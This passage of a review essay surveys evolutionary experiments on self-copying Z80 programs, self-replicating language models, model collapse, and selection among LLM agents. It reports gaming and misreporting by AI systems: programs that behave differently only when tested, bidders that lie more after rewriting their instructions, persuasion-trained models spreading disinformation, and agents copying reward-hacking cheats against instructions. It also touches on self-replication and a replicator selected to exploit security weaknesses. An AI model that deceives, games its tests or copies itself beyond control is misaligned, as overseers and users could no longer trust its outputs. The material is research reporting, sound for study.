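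Jha and colleagues then let agents inherit the timing rule along with the strategy. Cooperators took over when mutual defection reduced the pair's energy or left it unchanged. When mutual defection increased the pair's energy, cooperators still made up a substantial share of the population.

Something similar may happen among the Z80 programs. In Jha and colleagues' formal description, a new copy inherits whatever energy the overwritten program had left, so a program that steals from its partner and then overwrites it leaves its own copy with less energy. Stealing can still help a program overwrite its partner first, because programs with more energy run faster.

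One encounter that the researchers recorded step by step shows that speed doesn't always decide the outcome. A thief with 157 units of energy met a non-thief with 200. The thief's code began with two STEAL instructions in a loop, and after two thefts the thief had more energy than the non-thief. But by then the non-thief had overwritten the first STEAL. When the thief's loop returned to that point, the new bytes sent it to an instruction that made it halt, and the non-thief copied itself over the thief's code. The non-thief won because it damaged the thief's code early, and not stealing energy played no obvious part.

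The timing result suggests that theft is most dangerous where agents can immediately turn stolen resources into copies. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market that copied its most profitable agents, so theft would have posed this danger there if the agents had been able to rob each other.

### Neighbours and uneven energy

Jha and colleagues also placed programs on a grid, where each could meet only its four immediate neighbours. When every program had the same income, theft stayed rare with either kind of pairing. But programs on the grid became more alike and more complex, as measured by how much further their code could be compressed than single-byte frequencies would predict.

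How programs were paired mattered more when income depended on location. On the grid, efficient self-copiers emerged in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones. When partners came from anywhere, the population remained one of simple self-copiers with little energy. The researchers call this a collapse and attribute it to programs not being able to rely on a steady income. The programs did not die out, since every pair leaves two programs, and the collapse isn't evidence that thieves had taken over.

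### Earning energy

In another set of experiments, programs had to earn most of their energy by adding numbers. Each program received a random number x and had a fixed number b of its own. It could compute x + b alone, or it could add x to its partner's number y, but reading y took more instructions. Free energy was available only to programs whose reserves had fallen below a threshold.

The rewards formed another prisoner's dilemma. If both programs solved the joint sum, each received 144 units, and if both worked alone, each received 120. If only one solved the joint sum, it received 48 and its partner received 168.

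When the threshold for free energy was 25 percent of capacity, most programs came to solve the joint sum and few worked alone. Theft rose briefly while joint solutions evolved, then fell. Inheritance of both programs' energy may also help explain this, because a pair gets 288 units from the joint sum, compared with 240 if both work alone and 216 if they do different sums. Programs that met only neighbours solved the joint sum more often than programs paired at random.

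In these experiments, the more free energy was available, the fewer sums the programs solved. Cooperation depended on easy access to the partner's number. When programs had to evolve their own way of communicating it, success on the joint sum dropped sharply and more programs worked alone.

### Where exploitation spread

Theft spread widely under one set of rules. Jha and colleagues added an instruction for giving energy away without loss, stopped giving free energy to programs that had more than 128 units, and always ran the richer program in each pair first. With thefts fixed at 16 units, a large part of the population stole, even though programs met only their neighbours. When the order was random, theft either did not become common or did little to raise the population's energy.

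Another rule change made sharing common instead. The researchers charged each instruction to the program whose memory it used, regardless of which program was running it. A program could drop below 128 units by giving energy away, collect free energy, and then get back what it had given.

Making programs spend energy on memory also led to exploitation without the STEAL instruction. With STEAL switched off, some programs evolved to do their copying from the partner's half of the memory, which used the partner's energy. Jha and colleagues call this strategy mutualistic because the programs came to depend on each other. But parasites also use a partner's energy to reproduce, and counting STEAL instructions would not reveal this behavior.

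The main experiments also exclude theft without loss. If thieves kept everything they took, two thieves would each end up with 13 units in the payoff table, the same as two non-thieves, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. Jha and colleagues expect that evolution would then shift towards pure competition. The runs in which thieves kept 95 percent suggest that a small loss may be enough to keep them in the minority, but stolen money or processor time may lose no value.

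Non-thieves could also defend themselves by rewriting a thief's code, which programs with protected memory could not do. Income was set at 24 units because, in preliminary tests, programs with too little income starved before they could copy themselves, while those with too much did not need to interact for energy. The main results therefore come from an intermediate level of scarcity, and the predicted effect of making energy scarcer still needs a direct test.

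### Saving memory and running time

Scarcity can also make programs more economical without any theft. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues divided 524,288 random Z80 programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different formula to compute. A program that passed a short test on its formula was more likely to run with a partner, which gave it a chance to overwrite the partner.

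Memory was the first constraint, because the earliest self-copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. They displaced programs that could solve the tasks. Later self-copiers needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, which left room for arithmetic. They also survived mutation better, so they took over even without tasks, but tasks sped up the takeover.

The researchers then penalized long running times. A program that failed the test had a 30 percent chance of running with its partner. At the standard penalty, a program that passed after using all 512 steps had a 70 percent chance, and one that passed in 15 steps had a 99 percent chance. Across 800 runs, higher penalties led to shorter running times, mostly because programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. The programs solved tasks about as often as before.

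The penalty applied only to the test, and there was no penalty for copying. In a minority of runs, some programs evolved to halt only when tested. One of the processor's registers, which each store a single number, held the test input during the test and zero when the program ran with a partner. Programs that halted only when this register wasn't zero saved steps in nearly every test and could still run uninterrupted when they had a chance to reproduce. Some programs used the register to skip copying during the test, when the copy would have gone into memory that the system was about to discard.

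## Language models that reproduce themselves

An efficient Z80 program can copy itself in 11 instructions. Self-copying is harder for a language model, because it normally has no access to its own weights and can only write text. Hintze tested several ways around these limits, mostly with very small models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, and finally with one of 600 million.

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy |
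|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | None | Copying a file |
| Writing a text that trains the offspring | The text | Slips in writing the text | Training a small model |
| Mutating the weights | The altered weights | Random changes to the weights | Copying a file |
| Teaching | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Slips in writing the text | Days of processor time |

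Other researchers have tested whether agents can copy their own weight files. Exact copies add no variation for selection to act on, so Hintze's experiments focused on the other three ways of reproducing.

### A text that trains its own copier

When the offspring inherits a text, a computer runs the text as a program that creates a new language model. The program also trains the new model on the text, so the model learns to write it out. When prompted with "Let there be life!", the new model writes the text, and the cycle starts again. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out this scheme for self-reproducing machines, which need a description of themselves that they both follow and copy.

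The model writes one character at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes writes a wrong one, which is a mutation. A model that has memorised the text well makes fewer mutations. How well it memorises depends on the training instructions in the text, so the mutation rate is heritable.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the original text. To test whether other models could do the same, Hintze gave nine leading models a description of the task and allowed each up to five attempts. Five of the nine wrote a text whose offspring also reproduced. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights did too, but none of 18 models that ran on local machines did. The smallest model to succeed had 27 billion weights, far more than any of the models it would have to train.

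### A population on a fixed budget

The original text already copied itself well, and most changes to it were fatal. To test whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze needed one that copied itself less well and whose mutations did less damage. The new ancestor carried 48 short lines, called genes, whose values added up to the training settings, such as the size of the model and how fast it learned. A misspelt gene changed a setting slightly without breaking the program. With the ancestor's starting settings, only about 5.5 percent of copies were exact.

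Each generation had room for 100 replicators, and each replicator could use up to 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It used some of these to train itself and one trillion to produce each offspring. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The system then picked 100 of all the replicators' offspring at random for the next generation. A replicator's descendants could become more common if it trained with fewer operations, which left more for offspring, or if it copied itself more accurately, so that more of its offspring worked.

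In the first three generations after the ancestor, only 7 to 12 of the 100 replicators worked. By generation 16, 92 percent of copies were exact, and two mutations accounted for the improvement:

| Replicator | Training cost, in trillions of operations | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With a slightly wider model | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With faster learning as well | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

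Each mutation deleted the line break between two genes, which made both genes unreadable, so they no longer affected the settings. Widening the model made training take more compute and left the replicator with three fewer offspring, but it produced six times as many exact copies. All 88 working replicators in the last generation carried both mutations. The counts of exact copies show that the carriers had a large advantage, although drift can also cause a takeover like this. The experiment followed only one population, so it doesn't show how reliably selection would find such improvements.

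### Rewarding speed alone

In an earlier run, Hintze started with the same ancestor but picked parents in proportion to how little compute their training used, without checking whether their offspring worked. One mutant had lost its genes and barely trained its model, so it used almost no compute. In generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

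A fixed budget would have limited this mutant's spread. Even if training had used none of the budget, the mutant could have produced at most 40 offspring. Among 99 ancestors with 24 offspring each, that is less than 2 percent of the pool, and the line would have ended a generation later. There was no such limit when parents were selected only for low resource use, and a mutant that used a thousandth as much as its rivals was a thousand times as likely as each of them to be picked.

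The mutant destroyed the population without attacking the other replicators, by taking up places that working replicators needed. A program that cannot reproduce doesn't spread by itself, so the mutant could take those places only because the experimenter's rule assigned them to it. The breeder scenario, in which people decide what to copy, carries the same risk. If people choose by a measure that usually goes with good performance, such as speed, they may copy something that is fast but otherwise useless.

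### Drift in what selection ignored

Hintze also followed three single lines of descent for longer, one carrying a story, one carrying 100 facts and one carrying a controller for a simple game. Each line continued from the best offspring tested at each step. Selection was for reproduction in the first two lines and for the controller's score in the third.

In the lineage with the story, the number of operations needed to make a copy fell by a factor of more than 20,000, from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. The model also lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each character or word to the ones before it. A model that only has to recite one text doesn't need attention, because it can store which character belongs in which position. Selection for copying with less computation had removed much of what made it a language model. The story lost its title and some of its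 words, and its meaning moved steadily away from the original.

No useful mutation appeared in the lineage with the facts, so errors built up. The model still answered 84 questions after errors had changed 26 of the fact lines, so at least ten of the damaged lines must still have given the right answer. Most errors had changed the question and left the answer intact.

The line with the controller learned to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones about as fast as an ordinary search program working on the controller alone. Ten steps before the controller became perfect, though, the error that damaged the replicator's code for producing variation left it unable to write three of the twelve letters used in controllers. The existing controller still worked, but the line would have had fewer ways to adapt if the game had then changed.

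### Mutating the weights

Training a new model for every offspring takes a lot of computation. The alternative is to copy the parent's weights and change a few at random. The offspring then inherits weights instead of a text. It uses those weights to write a text, the program that copies and mutates them. In Hintze's version, the text also contained a controller for the block game. A model whose text failed to run left no offspring. Among the others, each additional trial out of 80 that the controller got right raised the expected number of offspring by 20 percent.

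Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor had 10,761 weights. At the highest rate, about one weight changed per copy on average, and at the lowest, about one copy in 31 differed from its parent.

The ancestor got half of the trials right. At every mutation rate, the working models improved on average to only between 57 and 60 percent, and no population came close to a perfect controller. Meanwhile the share of models that worked fell, faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out in a mutational meltdown.

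The stalling and the meltdowns have the same cause. Random changes to the weights could affect any part of the text, and the program code took up 1,430 of its 2,030 bytes. Most mutations that changed the text therefore damaged the code. A mutation rate high enough to improve the controller quickly was also high enough to destroy the copying program. The earlier line of descent had avoided this because its changes were deliberate and limited to the controller.

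Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived by independently evolving to stop mutating. In nearly all their working models, the weights had changed so that the model wrote a # in the middle of the instruction that made the mutations. Python ignores the rest of a line after a #, so these models copied their weights exactly. Like the non-mutators in Avida, they displaced the models that still mutated. Exact copying probably evolved at the highest mutation rate because avoiding mutation helped most there.

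Hintze then tried to prevent it by not letting any model identical to its parent reproduce. All 80 populations tested under this rule died out. At the lowest mutation rate, about 97 percent of copies are identical to their parent even in a healthy population, so the rule would have stopped nearly every model from reproducing. At higher rates, more copies differed from their parent, but more of them were broken.

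Changes to a model's weights can be deliberate rather than random. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion weights read its own weights, proposed edits, and continued with the edited version. Its accuracy rose about fivefold on one set of mathematics problems and more than threefold on another, although many of the edits it kept made it worse. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that diagnosed one of its own failures and edited the weights responsible for it. The edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen.

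These models improved themselves but did not multiply, so the results provide no evidence about selection. But a model that could copy its file and edit the copy well would combine easy reproduction with useful variation, which random mutation failed to do. Hintze proposes but did not test a similar method, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further on a collection of texts that it inherits and varies. This looks like a more plausible way for large language models to evolve than any method in the experiments. Such evolution would be largely Lamarckian, since each copy would inherit what its parent had learned.

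### Teaching a child from scratch

The tiny models had learned little beyond their own text. In the last experiment, Hintze tested whether a model with general knowledge could pass it on by teaching. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes on the order of 10²³ operations. Hintze used a teaching method that an amateur could afford.

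The parent wrote many texts without any prompt. The child had the same design as the parent but started with random weights, and learned to match the probabilities the parent gave to every possible next token. The child also occasionally trained on the text of the program that ran this process. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write such a program, so Hintze first trained it to recite one.

The child learned the program long before it learned much else. After about a billion tokens, most of the programs it wrote worked, and many were exact copies of the original. One child wrote a program that trained a grandchild.

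Knowledge passed on much more slowly. After 2 billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven standard tests. For example, guessing gets 25 percent right on questions with four options, so a child that scored 35 percent would have recovered a third of the margin of a parent that scored 55 percent. The child did best on text like the parent's own unprompted writing, and it kept more of the facts that the parent was most confident about.

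More teaching would help, but it isn't clear how much. The curve that best fits the results levels off at about 41 percent of the parent's margin. But a straight line fits nearly as well, so the child might eventually do better.

Producing a child model by sampling and training with 2 billion tokens took about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor that cost $100 to $200 to rent for that time, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Copying the parent's weight file takes seconds. With 10 billion tokens, producing a child would take 10 to 16 days, and producing 100 of them would occupy one consumer card for about four and a half years.

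The compute needed per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The smallest model that wrote a working replicator is 45 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B, so 2 billion tokens would take about 90 days of H200 time. At the same rental price, one poor copy would cost between $4,500 and $9,000. Most amateurs could not afford a population of these copies, but a company could. The loss of knowledge is a more serious obstacle than the price, because spending more money may not fix it.

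Teaching would matter most for a model that can't reach its own weight file. But Hintze's method needs the parent's probabilities for every token as well as its text, and a model available only through an online service may not be able to pass on those probabilities.

### Model collapse

If each child model knows less than its parent, the loss should grow over several generations of teaching. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this kind of decline "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Models first lose rare content, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

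Shumailov and colleagues traced the decline to three kinds of error: any sample is finite, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. Finite samples alone would cause collapse, even if the model and the training were perfect. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million texts that a parent model generates. If the child model is trained on a million of them, there is a 37 percent chance that none contains the fact. In that case the child never generates it, and later generations can't recover it from their parents.

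This is drift acting on facts instead of programs. The machine with ten slots eventually held only one program because each day's draw was random, and a chain of perfect learners would eventually repeat a single text for the same reason.

In their main test with language models, Shumailov and colleagues trained a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. The models became worse at predicting the original articles and began to write things the first model would never have written. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, the models declined only slightly.

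Discarding real data makes a large difference when language models train on earlier models' output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained chains of small language models on short stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, prediction errors increased with every generation. When the new output was added to the original stories and all the earlier output, errors stayed level or fell.

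They also proved a similar result for simple linear models. When new data replace the old, every generation adds one unit of error, so the total after ten generations is ten units. When data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i of the training data, and the error it adds shrinks with the square of that fraction. The total is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which is 1.55 units after ten generations and never reaches 1.65.

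*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, also for simplified models, that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether errors grow without limit over the generations. *Strong Model Collapse* instead compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, and a mixture can produce larger errors than real data without those errors continuing to grow.

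Many disagreements about model collapse are about what counts as collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in the research literature. In one case, researchers trained a model to generate images of faces, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse, and another took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the worst predictions depend on throwing away all real data in each generation, which AI developers don't do. They still consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

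Mixing in generated text can even make training more efficient. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction accuracy 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased pages gave no such speedup, and training only on generated textbooks did clearly worse than training on web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) also found that mixtures consistently beat generated text alone. These studies covered only one round of training on generated text, so they don't show what happens over many generations.

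The source material for generated text also matters. For *It's All Training* (2026), the company Pleias and several European universities trained a model of about the same size as Qwen3-0.6B entirely on generated text. The factual questions and answers were based on Wikipedia articles, while other parts, such as the arithmetic problems, came from templates. With about 160 billion tokens, less than half a percent of what Qwen3-0.6B had used, the model came within 0.7 percentage points of it on open-ended tests and 4.7 points on multiple choice. Larger models had produced the text, so the experiment did not test whether a model can teach another of its own size. But it suggests that a replicator could teach much better by basing its text on an encyclopedia than by generating text without a source.

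Selection can also slow the decline. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used two models with about 7 billion weights each. Over ten generations, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on text from the previous generation and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without any filter, this consistency rose for three generations and then fell well below its starting level. Discarding the 30 percent of each generation's text that scored worst on tests, such as answering questions from the text, prevented the fall, but discarding a random 30 percent did not.

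The quality filter is a form of selection, while the random filter only makes the sample smaller, which if anything strengthens drift. However, every generation in this experiment started from the same original model. That safeguard is missing when a child starts from random weights, as Hintze's did.

Model collapse is therefore a serious problem for a lineage that learns only from its own writing. A lineage that could download or archive real text could counter the problem by training on that text too. Developers already have real text, so collapse is unlikely to stop them from training new models partly on the output of old ones.

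### Competition without attack

Hintze's replicators competed only for the 100 places in the next generation, and they had no way to attack one another. Each had its own budget, so none could use up another's computing power. The sandbox also gave them no network access and prevented them from reading or writing in one another's folders. The lack of attacks is therefore not evidence of restraint, just as the absence of killers in Tierra was not.

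Even without those barriers, some kinds of theft would have been useless. By stealing a neighbour's trained model, an agent could have skipped training, which took about two fifths of the ancestor's budget in the population experiment. But the stolen model would have written the neighbour's text, so the thief would have spent its budget on the neighbour's offspring, much as parasites in Tierra ended up copying hyperparasites.

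Deleting rivals could have benefited a replicator more, depending on how many it could reach. With 100 equal replicators, deleting one rival raises the attacker's expected share of the next generation from 1 in 100 to 1 in 99. The 98 bystanders gain just as much without carrying the code for deletion. Selection would then favour the attacker only if that code reduced its offspring by less than about 1 percent. A routine that deleted all the other folders would leave only the attacker's offspring in the next generation, and it takes little more code than deleting one.

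Random spelling errors are unlikely to produce such a routine, but people or capable language models could write one into the ancestor. Hintze warns that people could already select a small replicator for exploiting a security weakness instead of for catching falling blocks.

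## Language-model agents under selection

Most of Hintze's mutations were spelling errors or random changes to weights, so few were useful. When a language model rewrites an agent's instructions, almost every variant is readable text that a new agent can follow. Selection therefore has many more usable variants to act on, and it can change the behaviour of a whole population within 25 rounds.

### Two markets for arithmetic

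Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market in which twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for pay. Rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced the prompts of bankrupt agents. All the agents ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A typical question was 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936, which is hard to answer without written working.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, so they broke even at 80 percent accuracy. The other had no fines but charged one unit for each token an agent wrote, so they broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The first agents got 37 percent of answers right and used about 310 tokens per answer. In either market they lost a little over 200 units a round on average, enough to bankrupt them in about five rounds.

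Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times for 25 rounds, along with ten populations that had no market. The table gives averages over the ten runs. A lineage is all the descendants of one founding agent.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Final share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
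| No market | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

By the last round, the average agent in the market with fines was making about 70 units a round. In the market that charged for tokens, the average agent was still losing about 60, because it wrote 160 tokens and earned only enough to cover 100. Answers would probably have become shorter still if the experiment had continued.

### Rewriting without selection

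A model that rewrites prompts may change them in a consistent direction even without selection. For example, it might tend to add instructions, and longer instructions might make agents more careful. The populations without a market were a test for this effect, because two of their agents were replaced at random each round.

Accuracy in these populations rose by 29 percentage points. The rise wasn't statistically significant with only ten runs, but it is large enough that rewriting prompts alone might explain up to half of the 57-point gain in the market with fines. It probably explains less, because that market replaced fewer than one agent per round and so rewrote prompts less often.

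In the market that charged for tokens, selection had to overcome any such tendency. Agents there ended up 57 points less accurate than agents without a market, so the fall from 37 to 10 percent probably understates the effect of selection.

The comparison also confirms that selection for short answers, rather than disuse, removed accuracy. Nothing depended on accuracy in the populations without a market either, yet they kept it.

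### Correlated traits

Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.78 among agents without a market, so it comes from the model's need to write out its working, not from selection.

Selection on one trait therefore changes the other. If accuracy changes by b points for each extra token, and selection changes average token use by T, accuracy should change by about b × T. This assumes a linear relationship and that new agents inherit both traits. Accuracy fell by about 1.8 points for every ten tokens saved in the market that charged for tokens, and rose by about 4.4 points for every ten tokens added in the market with fines. The relationship clearly isn't linear, and selection in the market with fines also acted directly on accuracy. A correlation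 between two traits may therefore predict the direction of an unwanted change but not its size.

Charging for both errors and tokens is an obvious remedy, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest it as a further experiment. But a buyer can fine only the errors they detect. A customer who cannot check the answers pays the same for right and wrong ones, as happened in the market that charged for tokens.

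Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had access to the market's payment rule, so none of them could have planned the collapse in accuracy. The rule could affect later prompts only by influencing which prompts were copied.

### Generosity over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, in which the agents knew the rules. Twelve agents began with ten units each and played 12 rounds of a donor game. In each pair, one agent could give up some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect its partner to repay it. But the donor could see how much its partner had given in the previous round, which allowed indirect reciprocity (helping those who have helped others).

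After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and then wrote their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

An agent's survival depended on being richer than others in the same population. A gift of 10 units left the donor 30 units worse off relative to the recipient, so selection could favour generosity only if other agents gave more to generous partners.

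Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of their five runs. First-generation donors gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of their units in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of generosity at the start, though five runs are too few to establish this. GPT-4o populations grew slightly poorer over the generations in every run, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations made gains that later collapsed.

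Selection may not explain these differences. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so the models may have tended to rewrite advice in different directions. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and they had no comparison populations in which survival was random.

### Newer models

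No one seems to have repeated this experiment with newer models. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a similar donor game in which agents gossip about each other. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), gossip can sustain cooperation in this game. But *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* did not replace poor agents with variants of rich ones.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied selection to agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Four newer models each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. In populations of 12, agents with higher payoffs were more likely to leave copies, until every agent had the same attitude. No new strategies arose, so the experiment tested which existing attitude would spread.

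In populations that started with four agents of each attitude, aggression took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the third expected by chance alone. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, which gave the other strategies plenty of time to retaliate. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, an aggressive agent averaged 1.9 points a round against a cooperative one, while two cooperative agents averaged 3.0 each.

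Cooperation lost most of this advantage when a tenth of all moves went wrong at random. With these errors, aggression took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs that started with eight aggressive agents out of 12. Chance alone would give 67 percent, so for most models selection no longer had much effect.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging result in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The model's strategies then played 20-round games in groups. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy the choices of those who earned more. In the table, welfare is the group's total earnings on a scale from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 100 (the best).

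| | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Harvesting a shared stock | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Contributing to the shared fund is less worthwhile for a player in a larger group. Each player can keep one unit or contribute it, in which case it doubles and the whole group shares the result. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64, so its net loss rises from half a unit to almost a whole unit. Willis and colleagues also point out that small groups sometimes consist entirely of public-spirited agents by chance, and these groups do very well. This is a form of assortment.

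Both experiments used GPT-5.4 Mini. Its cooperative strategies spread in the two-player game, but in groups of 64 its selfish strategies reached 65 percent of the population in the shared fund game and 80 percent in the disaster game. The rules therefore seem to matter more than the model. In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate directly against a defector, but agents in the group games saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out a defector.

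*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also found that the winner depended on the game. It simulated selection among cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents running the model Kimi-K2. The agents played by writing programs that could read each other's code. Cooperative agents did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but payoff-maximisers took over in a coin-collecting game.

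### Deceptive bidding

Competition can also change individual agents without an evolving population. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract. In one scenario, a client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. Each bidder met only one of these requirements, as one was too slow and the other too expensive. The client saw only what the bidders said about themselves. After a session, one bidder reviewed the result and rewrote its own instructions.

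This is individual learning. The bidder rewrote its instructions only once, and the experiment did not remove unsuccessful bidders or copy successful ones. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, the bidder had winning as an explicit goal and received feedback on whether it had won.

When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models lied in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before rewriting anything and in 90 to 98 percent afterwards. The share of statements that contained a lie rose more. For GPT-5, it rose from 64 to 78 percent, while the model's success rate rose from 6 to 48 percent. Rewriting therefore made an already common behaviour more frequent.

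The increase in success is hard to interpret. Before the rewriting, the two bidders' success rates added up to at most 16 percent, even though the client had to choose one of them. And some bidders that were advised to be honest made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders that received no such advice.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they did not test this by introducing a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones. Their experiment shows that a bidder can learn to deceive more, but not that honest bidders would die out.

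### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed models' weights instead of their instructions. Two 8-billion-weight models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of sales pitches, election statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between the two messages in each pair, and El and Zou trained the model on the winners. The audience selected among messages, but each model learned individually, and the models did not compete to be copied.

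Training made harmful content more common in nine of ten comparisons. Some of the percentage increases are large because the starting rates were small. The largest increase, 189 percent, was for disinformation, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's social media posts.

Harm and success did not always rise together. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent under the same training method, even though the posts became more popular. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9 to 1.3 percent, but the trained model won only 50.5 percent of comparisons with the original. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from training itself, as the populations without a market showed how much came from rewriting itself.

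The gains in persuasion with simulated customers also held with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. If developers chose models by sales, a trait that helps persuade people, such as overstating a product's quality, could therefore spread, much as short answers spread in the market that charged for tokens.

### Cheating by imitation

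Behaviour can spread through a population even if no agent is replaced. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

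Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work, 94 percent cheated if the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, and 4 percent cheated if it contained only honest work. The agents' weights never changed, and the experiment did not remove or copy any agent.

The method of cheating spread between agents, although they wrote their own code for it. This resembled heredity, because agents that saw a cheat tended to produce one. How often they copied the method depended heavily on how the record labelled it. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent did so when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

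Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, and that any working cheat shows them how to pass the test. If so, deleting a rejected cheat from the record might work better than marking it as rejected, but Vaid did not test this.

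Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated from the start. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12 percent. In small teams, however, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

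Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes rather than the full conversation, the gap shrank to 39 percent against 32 percent. Behavior also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had an accepted cheat in view.

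Imitation can change a population faster than bankruptcy, because agents don't have to fail before others adopt a more successful method. But an agent that has only copied a method can drop it when its surroundings change, while a new agent in the arithmetic market keeps the prompt it inherits.

### Few opportunities to attack

Agents in most of these experiments could not attack each other. In the arithmetic market, they never interacted directly. In the games of Zúñiga Bolívar and of Willis and colleagues, they could refuse to cooperate or overuse a shared resource, but they could not steal a rival's earnings or delete the rival. The deceptive bidders could harm the client, but that experiment did not evolve a population of agents.

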